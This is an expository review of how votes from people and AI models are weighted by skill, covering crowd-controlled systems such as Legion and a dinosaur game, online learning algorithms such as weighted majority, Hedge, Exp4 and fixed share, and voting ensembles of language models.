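Preference data also lack an independent right answer, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives this as a reason why ordinary quality checks for annotators do not carry over to them. Annotators get higher Dawid-Skene scores when they agree with the others, so someone who answers carefully but prefers shorter or blunter replies than most people do will look unreliable, and weighting will reduce that person's influence on the model. Higher benchmark scores cannot settle whether this is an improvement, because an AI judge with majority tastes would score the weighted model higher.

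*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on consistency instead. An annotator's votes would count for less if their answer changed when the same question came back later, reworded or with the two replies in reverse order. This would catch careless annotators without penalizing unusual tastes, but it could miss someone who is consistently careless, such as an annotator who always chooses the longer reply.

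## Does weighting help when many controllers steer in real time?

Weighting votes by skill has greatly improved live control in simulation, but there is little evidence from real players. The main experiment with people had only nine players, and its weights also changed how quickly the system acted, so the higher score under weighting may not reflect better choices. Some AI agents now vote on every step of a task, but the only comparison of equal and weighted voting among them based the weights on the model's confidence in each proposal, not on past accuracy.

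### What live control adds

Unlike a label on a photograph, a command to a running system changes the situation that the controllers face next, so the system has to settle each vote before it can take another. *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?* (2025) describes a group of language models in which a separate model finds the most common response in each round, and the environment reacts to that response before the next round starts.

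The system also has to decide which inputs belong to the same vote, because players who see the same obstacle press their keys at slightly different moments. If the time window for each vote is too short, their inputs fall into different votes. If it is too long, the dinosaur reacts late, or one vote mixes reactions to two obstacles.

Several actions may each be acceptable alone but fail when combined. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the leading option changes halfway because some people have stopped voting, the robot may drive straight into the obstacle, even though every vote was part of a sensible plan. The log-odds weights don't address this, because they assume separate decisions, each with one correct answer.

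Finally, waiting for more votes takes time. Bigham, Lasecki and Wobbrock (2015), in *Target Acquisition and the Crowd Actor*, measured this delay on a simple task, clicking a target on a screen. They recorded 200 crowd workers separately, then combined the recordings into groups of ten to simulate workers clicking at the same time.

| Rule for a group of ten | Time to click | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
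| One average worker, for comparison | 921 ms | 5.5% |
| Use the first click | 610 ms | 9.0% |
| Average the first three clicks | 742 ms | 1.1% |
| Average all ten clicks | 1,469 ms | 0.9% |

Waiting for the last seven clicks doubled the time but prevented almost no more errors. None of these rules used skill weights. On a task like this, a few quick, equally weighted inputs already remove most of the errors that weighting could correct.

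### Legion and its temporary leaders

Legion, a system from 2011, lets a crowd of online workers operate a program on someone else's computer. It streams part of the screen to the workers and turns their key presses and mouse clicks into one stream of input. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, compared five ways of merging the inputs:

- *Solo* gives control to one worker.
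- *Mob* passes on every input from every worker.
- *Vote* takes a weighted majority once a second.
- *Active* gives control to a random worker and picks another if that worker stops responding.
- *Leader* gives control to the worker with the highest weight, and chooses again at the start of each short time window.

The leader's inputs take effect at once, so nobody waits for a count, and one person can follow a plan for as long as they stay in charge. After each window, Legion updates every worker's weight by comparing that worker's inputs with the whole crowd's:

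$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha\,w_i+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_i\cdot c}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Here *aᵢ* lists the share of worker *i*'s inputs that went to each action, and *c* lists the same shares for the crowd. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no action in common. If 70% of the crowd's presses are "up", 20% "right" and 10% "left", a worker who presses only "up" scores 0.95, and one who presses only "left" scores 0.14. The constant *α* is below 1, so older agreement counts for less.

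Lasecki and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks, with ten trials of each method. In one, the crowd drove a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle. In the other, the crowd copied a table from a whiteboard into a spreadsheet.

| Method | Robot trials completed | Average time | Spreadsheet trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 | 56 s | not tested |
| Mob | 8 | 206 s | not tested |
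| Vote | 8 | 232 s | 0 |
| Active | 10 | 166 s | 9 |
| Leader | 10 | 102 s | 9 |

These trials show that a weighted vote can fail completely where one person in control succeeds. The spreadsheet allowed many different keys and clicks, and workers could fill it in any order, so their votes rarely supported the same plan. The trials don't compare weighted votes with equal ones, because Legion's vote already used weights.

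The comparison between *leader* and *active* comes closest to testing the weights, since both put one worker in control but only *leader* uses weights to choose that worker. *Leader* was 64 seconds faster on the robot task. Lasecki and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but if the two sets of trials were independent, their averages and standard deviations give a *t* value of about 1.1, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance. On the spreadsheet task, *leader* was 22 seconds faster, which was not significant. The two methods also change controllers at different times, so even a clear difference would not be due to the weights alone.

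Looking back on the project in *Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems*, Lasecki (2013) called the temporary leader the most effective method. It was still slower than a capable person working alone, since three local students, each working alone, took 46 seconds on average to drive the robot to the kettle. In *Introducing Shared Character Control to Existing Video Games* (Loparev, Lasecki and colleagues), players also rated the method above passing on everyone's inputs, although the ratings measured how much they liked it, not how well they played.

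Legion's weights measure agreement, and workers could earn a larger bonus by agreeing with the crowd. When an early version showed them the crowd's choice, they copied it, and the quality of their input fell.

### How the Crowdsourcing Controller sets its scores

The best-known case of a crowd controlling a game, Twitch Plays Pokémon, used equal votes. Starting in 2014, viewers of a video stream played one Pokémon game by typing commands into a chat. In "anarchy" mode, the game carried out every command. In "democracy" mode, as Loparev and colleagues describe it, the game carried out only the most popular command in each 20-second period. Democracy was slower but got the players past the hardest challenges. A 20-second vote would be too slow for the dinosaur game, where players have to jump within a fraction of a second.

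Lesniak and Maistro built their Crowdsourcing Controller for that kind of speed. It groups inputs into **input frames**, which are short periods in which each player has at most one vote. A static frame always has the same length. A dynamic frame depends on when the players act:

1. Each input enters a queue and expires after 300 milliseconds.
2. When about half the players have an input in the queue, the controller waits another 150 milliseconds.
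3. It then takes a vote on everything in the queue and empties it.

With weighted votes, step 2 adds up the players' reliability scores instead of counting the players. Weights then affect both which command wins and when the system issues it.

Every player starts with a score of 1. After each frame, the controller counts the votes for each input, with every player counting once. An input is "viable" if it has at least a fraction *γ* of the votes for the most popular input. This agreement threshold allows for situations with more than one reasonable command. If every input is viable, no score changes. Otherwise, the players who chose a non-viable input lose points, and the others share what they lost:

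$$\text{loss}=\delta\,\frac{v_{\max}}{v},\qquad \text{gain}=L\,\frac{v}{\sum_{\text{viable}}v_k^2}$$

Here *v* is the number of votes for the player's own input, *v*ₘₐₓ is the number for the most popular input, and *L* is the total score that the losing players gave up. The constant *δ*, which Lesniak and Maistro set to 0.05, controls how fast scores change. The scores always add up to the number of players.

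In the earlier example, four of nine players jump, three duck and two do nothing. With *γ* at 0.6, an input needs at least 2.4 votes, so jumping and ducking are both viable. Each player who does nothing loses 0.1, each jumper gains 0.032 and each ducker gains 0.024. With *γ* at 0.8, ducking is no longer viable, so each ducker loses 0.067 and each jumper gains 0.1. The choice of *γ* thus determines whether the three votes for ducking count as evidence of skill or of error. Lesniak and Maistro used 0.8 in their simulation and 0.6 with real players.

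When a player's score falls below zero, their vote counts against the option they chose, as with a negative log-odds weight. This could mislead the group if a player's connection fails for a minute and they return to play well. To limit this, the controller doesn't let any score fall below −0.5.

A player's score has no upper limit, and in Lesniak and Maistro's simulation one player ended with a score of about 7 out of a total of 14. They nevertheless considered it very unlikely that one player's score would rise far above the others', because a high score requires other players to vote the same way.

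The update rule also has a flaw that may not show up in the simulation. It rewards players for making the most common choice, even when the weighted vote selects a different one. A strong player who correctly overrules the crowd therefore loses points.

### Fourteen artificial players

In the simulation, 14 programs played together. One was perfect, and the other 13 were copies of it with various amounts of noise, delay and error. Three of the copies were good, and the other ten were much worse on average. The game score measures how long the dinosaur survives.

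| Frames | Mean score, uniform majority | Mean score, weighted majority |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 94 | 309 |
| Dynamic | 474 | 852 |

Weighting raised the score with both kinds of frame, and switching to dynamic frames also raised it. For an equal vote, the better timing of dynamic frames raised the score from 94 to 474, a larger gain than weighting gave.

The static-frame result is clearer evidence for weighting. Static frames end at fixed times, so the weights could affect only which command won. With dynamic frames, the weights also affected timing. By the end, the perfect player and one good player together had enough weight to start the 150-millisecond countdown, whereas equal voting needed about seven players. Some of the increase from 474 to 852 may therefore come from quicker reactions. Each average also covers only six consecutive runs.

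The perfect player averaged 1,182 when playing alone, so the weighted group did much worse than its best member. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the early runs, when the controller was still learning the scores, and part from the delay in collecting votes. A group with such a player would have done better to give that player control as soon as it could identify them.

The simulated group also suited this method unusually well. The top four players ended with a combined score above 18, so the other ten must have averaged below −0.4, close to the floor. The weighted vote was by then in effect a vote among four strong players, while the other ten players' votes counted slightly against whatever they chose. The controller could identify those four by agreement alone because the weak players made different kinds of errors. If all ten had made the same error, they would have been the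 majority, and the rule would have raised their scores instead.

Lesniak and Maistro also checked how often each rule's commands matched those from the Dawid-Skene method, which they ran afterwards on all the recorded inputs. With dynamic frames, they report the uniform majority's agreement as 94.40% in the text but 99.15% in the table. The weighted majority agreed 99.37% of the time, so its advantage is either about 5 points or about 0.2. Agreement is a poor guide to performance here. With static frames, the weighted vote matched Dawid-Skene less often than the equal vote did (95.53% against 97.14%), but its game score was three times as high.

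### Nine human players

Nine university students then played with three versions of the controller. With dynamic frames, the weighted vote averaged 255 points and the equal vote 194. With static frames, the weighted vote averaged 76. Lesniak and Maistro left out the equal vote with static frames to avoid tiring the players and because it had done worst in the simulation. The student test therefore lacked a comparison of weighted and equal votes with static frames, the only comparison in which weights could not affect timing.

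The 61-point difference could easily be luck. Each average comes from only ten scored runs, and scores vary widely because a single mistake ends a run. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant, the scores' standard deviation would be about as large as their mean. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of about 100 points. Even if the scores varied half as much, a 61-point gap would not be unusual between two equally good rules.

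The players' inputs also left little for weights to improve. Five of the nine players agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, and players differed mostly in when they pressed a key, not which key. With dynamic frames, the equal vote issued the same commands as Dawid-Skene applied afterwards, so estimating each player's skill more carefully would not have changed any commands. The weighted vote scored higher, even though it matched Dawid-Skene only 96.19% of the time.

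Lesniak and Maistro suggest that the weighted version did better because a few high-scoring players could reach the frame's threshold sooner, which helps with obstacles that need a fast reaction. This explanation fits the data better than the idea that weighting improved the choice of command. Faster reactions could still be a real benefit of weighting, since players with good timing may be the right ones to decide when to jump. But a lower threshold with equal votes might have worked as well. To find out, an experiment would have to weight votes only for timing in one version and only for the choice of command in another.

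Lessel, Vielhauer and Krüger, in *CrowdChess*, avoided the timing problem by giving a group a full minute for each chess move. Twelve viewers of a live stream suggested moves against a computer, and a strong chess program rated every suggestion. Lessel and colleagues could then apply different voting rules to the same suggestions in all 31 positions:

- An equal vote chose the best available suggestion in 20 positions.
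- Weighting players by the quality of their earlier suggestions raised this to 22.
- Weighting players by their agreement with the group also gave 22.

Choosing one player's suggestion at random found the best one in 16 positions. Most of the improvement over a random choice therefore came from voting itself, and a difference of two positions is weak evidence about the effect of the weights. None of the players was experienced at chess or consistently better than the rest, so there was also little difference in skill for the weights to reflect.

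### AI agents that vote on every step

Most AI agents that vote on each step count the votes equally. The agent in *ARIES* (2025) asks a language model for its next action several times, because the answers vary even in the same situation, and takes the most frequent one. *AppCopilot* mentions weighting by past performance as an option, but its phone agent doesn't use it. If the vote is for a tap, the agent combines the proposed screen positions into a central point. That works when the proposals cluster around one button, but if they are split between two, the tap could land between them.

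Equal weights make sense when all the votes are samples from one model given the same information. The samples are equally reliable before anyone looks at their content, so weighting them by track record gives them all the same weight.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used equal votes to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led by three votes. If there are two possible answers and each sample is independently right 99% of the time, a three-vote lead gives odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, that the leading answer is correct. That would still leave about one expected error in a million moves, so the samples must have been more than 99% reliable. The puzzle is also far more forgiving than live control, because the system can collect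 as many votes as it needs before each move.

A system can still weight samples from one model by how confident the model was in each. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* compares equal voting with a method that uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words to discard weak candidates and weight the rest. The table shows the share of web tasks completed and, for that method, reports the most successful of three versions.

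| Benchmark | Candidates per step | Equal votes | Confidence-weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 5 | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| WebArena-Lite | 10 | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 5 | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 10 | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| GoBrowse | 5 | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| GoBrowse | 10 | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| GoBrowse | 20 | 87.8% | 90.3% |

The average gain is about one point, and it would be smaller without picking the best of the three versions. With ten candidates on WebArena-Lite, the other two versions did worse than equal votes. One reason for the small gain is that all ten candidates agreed on about 40% of the steps in that test, and weights can't change a unanimous vote.

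Asking a model to judge the candidates made more difference. With five candidates per step on Online-Mind2Web, replacing the vote with this judge raised success from 20.2% to 27.4%. Using the judge only when the vote was close raised it to 32.0%, although that was the best result among several settings for what counted as close. The judge was less useful when the candidates largely agreed. On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed 35.0% of tasks in which the judge overruled a strong majority at least once, compared with 46.9% of the others. Harder tasks might account for some of that gap, but in one case the judge overruled nine of ten candidates that had correctly chosen to scroll down, and clicked on the wrong category.

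In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model pick one of four or eight proposed actions at each step, instead of using a vote. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, this raised the success rate of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. The success rate of a larger model, K2-Horizon-375B, rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. The stronger models that picked the actions score above 80% on these tasks by themselves, so these combinations, like the 14 artificial players, did worse than their best member.

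The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer steps but produced roughly four to nine times as much text in total. With eight proposals per step, the share of Qwen's attempts that exceeded the eight-hour limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4%.

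## Can weights be updated as results come in and skills change?

A system can learn its weights as it runs by cutting a voter's weight after each mistake. Simple rules of this kind keep the group's number of mistakes close to that of its best member, even if voters' errors are correlated or their skills change. But they aren't guaranteed to beat an equal vote, and they learn more slowly when the system gets feedback only on the commands it issued.

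### The weighted majority algorithm

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) starts every voter with a weight of 1. In each round, the group decides by weighted majority and then learns the right answer. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each voter who was wrong by a fixed factor *β* below 1. If *β* is one half, a voter who has been wrong three times has a weight of 1/8. The algorithm can reduce weights after every round or only when the group was wrong, and the guarantee is the same.

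Suppose there are *n* voters, the best of them makes *m* mistakes, and the group makes *M*. The proof follows the total weight of all the voters, which starts at *n*:

1. When the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind wrong answers. The algorithm multiplies that part by *β*, so the total falls to at most (1 + *β*)/2 of what it was.
2. After *M* group mistakes, the total is therefore at most *n*((1 + *β*)/2)^*M*.
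3. The best voter still has a weight of at least *β*^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that.

Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives

$$M\;\le\;\frac{\ln n+m\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}$$

Littlestone and Warmuth prove this for two options. The same argument works for three or more options if exactly one is correct, because the correct option cannot have had more weight than the option that won.

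With 14 voters, a best voter who errs 10 times and a *β* of one half, the limit is

$$\frac{\ln 14+10\ln 2}{\ln(4/3)}=33.3$$

so the group makes at most 33 mistakes, however long the run and however badly the other 13 voters do. Doubling the number of voters raises the limit only to 35. If three of the 14 voters each err at most 10 times, it falls to 29.

Setting *β* to zero removes a voter after one mistake. If one of the 14 voters is perfect, the group makes at most 3 mistakes, but if every voter errs at least once, the group may have no voters left.

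### Hedge and regret

The limit above is always at least twice the best voter's number of mistakes, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below two, as *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains. Suppose two voters always disagree, and the correct answer is always the one the group didn't choose. The group is then wrong every time, but one of the voters is wrong at most half the time. Obstacles in a game don't respond to the vote like this, but a guarantee for every possible sequence of answers has to allow for it.

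Choosing at random solves the problem. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who divides each bet among friends according to how well they have been doing. Their algorithm, **Hedge**, follows one voter in each round, chosen with probability

$$P(\text{follow voter }i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}$$

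where *Lᵢ* is the number of mistakes voter *i* has made so far and *η* sets how fast weights fall. Mistakes can also be partial, with any loss between 0 and 1.

**Regret** is the number of mistakes the group makes beyond those of the voter who turns out to have been best. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this limit for *N* voters over *T* rounds:

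$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}\qquad\text{with }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}$$

For 14 voters and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's limit is about 36 extra mistakes beyond the best voter's, and each mistake cuts a voter's weight by about 14%. If the best voter errs 100 times, Hedge makes at most 136 mistakes on average. The deterministic rule's limit would be about 235, even with the best choice of *β*. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's limit grows to 115 extra mistakes, or about one per 87 rounds.

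Some of this regret comes from luck that no rule could have predicted. If all 14 voters toss coins for 1,000 rounds, the luckiest will make about 27 fewer mistakes than average, so any algorithm will have a regret of about 27 even though no voter is more skilled than the others. The textbook uses this kind of example to show that, with many voters and rounds, no algorithm can guarantee a lower regret than Hedge.

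### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds even if the voters share errors, get tired or misreport to keep their weight. But it compares the group only with its best single member, which can be a low standard. Hedge follows one voter at a time, so with nine independent 70% voters it is right 70% of the time, while an equal vote among them is right 90.1% of the time. With the earlier group of two 90% voters and three 60% voters, Hedge cannot exceed 90%, while log-odds weights reach 92.7%.

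One remedy is to add combined votes to the list of voters. Littlestone and Warmuth's method works with any source of predictions, so the uniform majority can be a fifteenth voter and a log-odds vote a sixteenth. Hedge's limit on regret then rises only from 36.3 to 37.2, and it covers regret measured against those two votes as well as against the best individual.

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, measure regret against the best possible weighted vote. Each round, their algorithm puts a range around each language model's estimated accuracy, assumes every model performs at the top of its range, and calculates the best weights for those accuracies. With nine models answering school mathematics questions, it reached 92.7% accuracy, matching the highest they calculated for any weighted vote among those models. The main results compare it with another search algorithm, which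 reached 60.4%, but not with an equal vote.

This stronger guarantee needs the stronger assumptions that each model's accuracy stays fixed and that the models' errors are independent. The algorithm also has to consider every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, which means 512 patterns for nine models and about a billion for thirty. And it needs a score for every model's answer, including those that lost the vote.

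### When the system sees only what it did

A live controller rarely gets that much information. If the dinosaur ducks and hits the obstacle, the result shows that ducking was wrong, but not whether jumping or doing nothing would have worked. If it ducks and survives, jumping might have worked too. Researchers call this **bandit feedback**, after the slot machine, which shows only the result of the lever you pulled.

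In one easy case, exactly one of two options is right, so the result of either reveals the result of the other, as Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) point out in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*.

Otherwise, a system that always issues the command with the most weight may never test the voters who disagree. A player with a low score could be right about every high obstacle and never get the chance to show it. The usual solution is to choose the command at random, with probabilities equal to the shares of weight behind each, and then to correct for how likely each command was to get a test:

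$$\text{estimated loss of a command}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{observed loss}}{\text{probability of issuing it}} & \text{if the system issued it}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose jumping has 60% of the weight, ducking 30% and doing nothing 10%. If the system ducks and fails, it adds 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 mistakes to the record of each player who voted to duck, and none to anyone else's. The system would duck only 30% of the time, so voting for a command that would fail adds exactly 1 mistake on average. But a single failure can add far more. If the failed command had only 1% of the weight, each player who voted for it gets 100 mistakes at once.

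The algorithm that uses these estimates to update the voters' weights is called Exp4. The textbook limits its expected regret to

$$\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$$

where *K* is the number of commands. For 3 commands, 14 voters and 1,000 rounds this is about 126 mistakes, compared with 73 from the same style of proof when the system sees every result. Put another way, the system needs three times as many rounds to bring its average regret down to the same level. Better algorithms can't remove this cost, since Chase and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret is of the order of √(*TK* ln(*N*/*K*)).

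Real control is harder still, because these methods compare the group with the best voter only in the situations the group met. A player who would have jumped earlier might never have landed in front of the next obstacle, so a limit of 126 extra mistakes doesn't limit how much sooner the dinosaur dies than it would have under the best voter. The textbook makes the same distinction in medicine, where the theory fits treating a series of different patients but not treating one patient repeatedly, because each treatment changes the patient's condition.

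Scoring players on agreement, as Lesniak and Maistro did, avoids the problem of missing results but doesn't measure success. An outside check on the rejected options gives better information, where one exists. In *CrowdChess*, for example, a chess program rated every suggestion.

### When the best voter changes

A long record can make the weights slow to adapt when skills change. Suppose player A is perfect for 500 rounds while player B guesses, and then they swap for the next 500, with everyone else guessing throughout. At the halfway point, B has made about 250 more mistakes than A. Hedge keeps giving A most of the weight until A has made about as many mistakes as B, which takes nearly all of the second half. The group therefore makes about 250 mistakes in that half, no better than tossing a coin. The guarantee still holds, because every voter also made about 250 mistakes or more over the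 whole run.

One remedy is to count old results less, as Legion does with its measure of agreement. If each result loses 1% of its importance every round, a result from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. A 70% voter's estimated reliability then has a standard error of about 3 points, however long the record is. If results lose 10% a round, the estimate adapts much faster, but its standard error rises to about 10 points, which brings back the problems of a short track record.

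Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop cutting a voter's weight once it is a small enough share of the total, so that no weight falls too low to recover. In the example of A and B, if each cut halves a weight and cutting stops at a tenth of an equal share, their theorem limits the group to 25 mistakes in each half.

The best-known method is the **fixed-share** rule of Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After the usual cut for mistakes, which gives voter *i* a weight of *vᵢ*, every voter pays a fixed fraction *α* into a pool, and the algorithm divides the pool equally. In its simplest version the new weight is

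$$w_i=(1-\alpha)\,v_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j$$

With 14 voters and an *α* of 1%, even the worst voter keeps at least 1/1,400 of the total weight. If each mistake halves a voter's weight, B overtakes A after A makes about ten mistakes, instead of about 250.

Fixed share competes with a harder standard than the best single voter. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it as splitting the run into segments and picking the best voter for each one in hindsight. Herbster and Warmuth show that if the best voter changes *k* times, and this ideal sequence of voters makes *L* mistakes, the extra loss of one version is at most of the order of

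$$k\ln N+k\ln\frac{L}{k}$$

The cost depends on how often the best voter changes, not on the length of the run.

The difficulty is choosing *α*. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that a value of 0 gives ordinary weighting, which doesn't allow for change, while a value of 1 gives a fixed mixture, whose weights don't respond to results. A reasonable starting point is the expected number of changes per round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds that Exp4 can be adapted to shifting conditions, so tracking is possible even when the system has only the results of its own commands.

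An AI voter's skill tends to change in jumps. A new model version or prompt can alter it overnight, and several voters built on the same model may all change together. If the operator knows when the change happened, they can adjust the weight without waiting for mistakes, by keeping only a fraction of the old record as pseudo-counts so that new results count for more. Suppose a model had 90 right answers out of 100 before an update and 5 out of 10 after it. Counting all 110 answers equally gives a log-odds weight of 1.85, while keeping a tenth of the old record gives 0.85. The operator can also test the model on a large set of gold tasks before it rejoins the vote, which would be slow and expensive with people.

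### When skill depends on the task

Forgetting old results doesn't help if a voter is always good at one kind of task and poor at another. Suppose 80% of obstacles are low and 20% are high, and the group consists of two generalists and a specialist in high obstacles. Within each kind of obstacle, the three voters err independently.

| | Low obstacles | High obstacles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
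| Each generalist | 90% | 55% | 83% |
| Specialist | 60% | 95% | 67% |
| Vote with one weight per voter | 91.8% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| Vote with a weight per voter and obstacle type | 91.8% | 95.0% | 92.4% |

As in Gao and Zhou's example of common and rare tasks, a single weight per voter lets the wrong voters decide the less common kind of case. Separate weights for each kind let the specialist alone decide how to handle high obstacles.

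Separate scores are each based on less data. On only five gold tasks with high obstacles, the specialist typically gets 5 right and each of the two generalists gets 3. Shrinking each score towards that voter's overall accuracy, with pseudo-counts that total ten, gives the specialist a weight of 1.27 and each generalist 1.12, so the generalists still win when they agree. With 20 such tasks and scores of 19, 11 and 11, the weights are 1.79, 0.59 and 0.59, and the specialist outvotes the two generalists together.

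Running Hedge separately on 800 low and 200 high obstacles, with 14 voters, also raises the limit on regret from 36 to 49 mistakes. But regret is then measured against the best voter for each type instead of the best voter overall. With the voters in the table, using the best voter for each type would lead to about 90 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, compared with 170 for a generalist throughout, so the split is well worth making. It would not be worth making with dozens of types and small differences in skill.

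Language models do specialise. Among the nine models that Rozza and colleagues tested, olmo2-1b was one of the weakest overall but the best at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Methods that tried to learn such differences without labels still did worse than a single score per model:

- SkillAggregation, which can learn skills that depend on the question, was right on 73.2% of the 1,440 multiple-choice questions. Rozza and colleagues' own method, with one reliability per model, was right on 76.6%.
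- Smoothie, which estimates quality from how similar the models' outputs are, was right on 66.3% of all 1,560 questions when it used one estimate per model, and on 64.2% when it estimated quality for each question.

The Smoothie result is the closer comparison, since SkillAggregation differs from the winning method in other ways too. Short records may be part of the explanation. The benchmark has only 120 GSM8K problems, and the methods learned from half the questions, so a separate mathematics score would have rested on about 60 problems. Even with one reliability score per model, the vote beat the best overall model by 20 points on GSM8K.

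## Does weighting help when the voters are AI models?

Weighting by estimated skill has beaten equal voting in most tests with AI models, but beating the best single model has been much harder. The gains over equal voting have ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points. As with human crowds, the gain is large when the voters differ widely in skill and small when they are about equally good.

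### Nine small models

Rozza and colleagues tested nine models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The weakest model alone answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The researchers split the questions in half ten times, each time learning the weights on one half and scoring the votes on the other. They also varied how much of each model's output the vote could use.

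| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Weights from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| The most common of eight sampled answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| The shares of all eight sampled answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

In the bottom row, a model can divide its vote. If five of its eight samples are A and three are B, then A gets five eighths of the model's weight and B gets three eighths. Suppose two equally weighted models split this way and a third, with the same weight, answers B all eight times. If each model casts one vote for its most common answer, A wins by two to one. If the models divide their votes, B wins by 1.75 to 1.25, because the third model's whole vote goes to B. The extra samples alone don't explain the improvement, since taking the most common of eight answers was hardly better than taking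 one.

Weighting beat equal voting by about 5 to 12 points in every row, but only the weighted votes that kept the shares beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%. The 76.9% vote's lead over that model has a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.6 points. When the best model also used eight samples on the mathematics questions, it scored 75.3%, and the interval for the lead began at zero.

The weights helped mainly on the roughly one-third of questions where at least one model gave the right answer but that answer did not have the most votes. An equal vote got 6% of these right, because some ties happened to be broken in favor of the right answer, while the one-answer vote with weights from agreement got 45% right. Where the right answer did have the most votes, the same weights overturned it on 6% of questions. Across all questions, the gains raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points and the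 losses lowered it by about 4.

Fitting the weights to an answer key instead of to agreement made no clear difference. With shares, the weights from agreement did 0.6 points better, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 2.0 points once Rozza and colleagues allowed for the randomness in fitting both sets of weights.

### Where the gain over the best model came from

The 1,560 questions come from four collections: MMLU (school and professional subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The last two columns of the table both use the shares of eight samples.

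| Collection | Questions | Best single model | One equal vote each | Equal weights, shares | Agreement weights, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 240 | 72.6% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| GSM8K | 120 | 59.8% | 71.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 600 | 80.2% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| HellaSwag | 600 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 67.1% | 73.9% |

The weighted vote beat the best overall model by 1.9 points, and about 1.5 of those points came from GSM8K, the smallest collection. Little of the gain on GSM8K came from weighting. The best overall model is poor at mathematics, so even the plain equal vote beat it by 12 points there, and weights added only 1.5 points to the equally weighted shares.

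On the other three collections, weighting added 5 to 7 points to the score of the equally weighted shares, but this mostly raised the vote back to the best model's level. Weighting therefore helped most where one model alone could have done almost as well. A simpler system that used the best model for each collection would have scored 76.3%, nearly the same as the weighted vote, but picking those models would require an answer key.

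The weighted vote also takes more compute because it runs all nine models. It uses an average of 22 billion parameters per question, while the best model has 3 billion.

Smaller panels were less dependable. Rozza and colleagues repeated the test with every possible panel of three, five or seven of the models. With seven, the weighted vote matched or beat the best member in every panel. With three, it did so in 82% of panels, but its losses in the rest were large enough to bring its average 0.7 points below the best member's.

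The vote was badly overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were right. One likely cause is that the calculation treats the nine models as independent and each model's eight samples as separate pieces of evidence. On the multiple-choice questions, those samples are just repeated draws from a single set of probabilities the model computed. Overconfidence doesn't change which answer wins, but a system that asked a person for help whenever its confidence fell below 90% would hardly ever ask.

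### Using how models' answers go together

Ai and colleagues, who derived the log-odds weight for several options, also propose a rule that doesn't use reliability scores. It adapts the surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 for human crowds. That rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, on the theory that a knowledgeable minority can anticipate the crowd's mistake.

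The adapted version, called **inverse surprising popularity**, uses language models' past answers instead of asking them to make predictions. It counts how often each model chose an option when another model chose a given one. For each vote on the current question, it then looks up how the other models usually answer when that voter chooses a different option. These figures give the expected support for every option, and the winner is the option whose actual support exceeds its expected support by the most.

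With two options in random order, the whole procedure reduces to a weighted majority with the weights

$$w_j=1+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}$$

where *N* is the number of models and *cᵢⱼ* is the same agreement score between two voters as in label-free estimation. A model that tends to agree with the others gets more weight. The original surprisingly popular rule has a minus sign in place of the plus, so it gives such a model less.

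In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess. The formula gives each accurate model a weight of 1.33 and each guesser a weight of 1, so the group is always right. Under equal voting, the vote is tied whenever both guessers are wrong, and the group is right 87.5% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule selects the guessers' answer in those cases, and the group is right 75% of the time.

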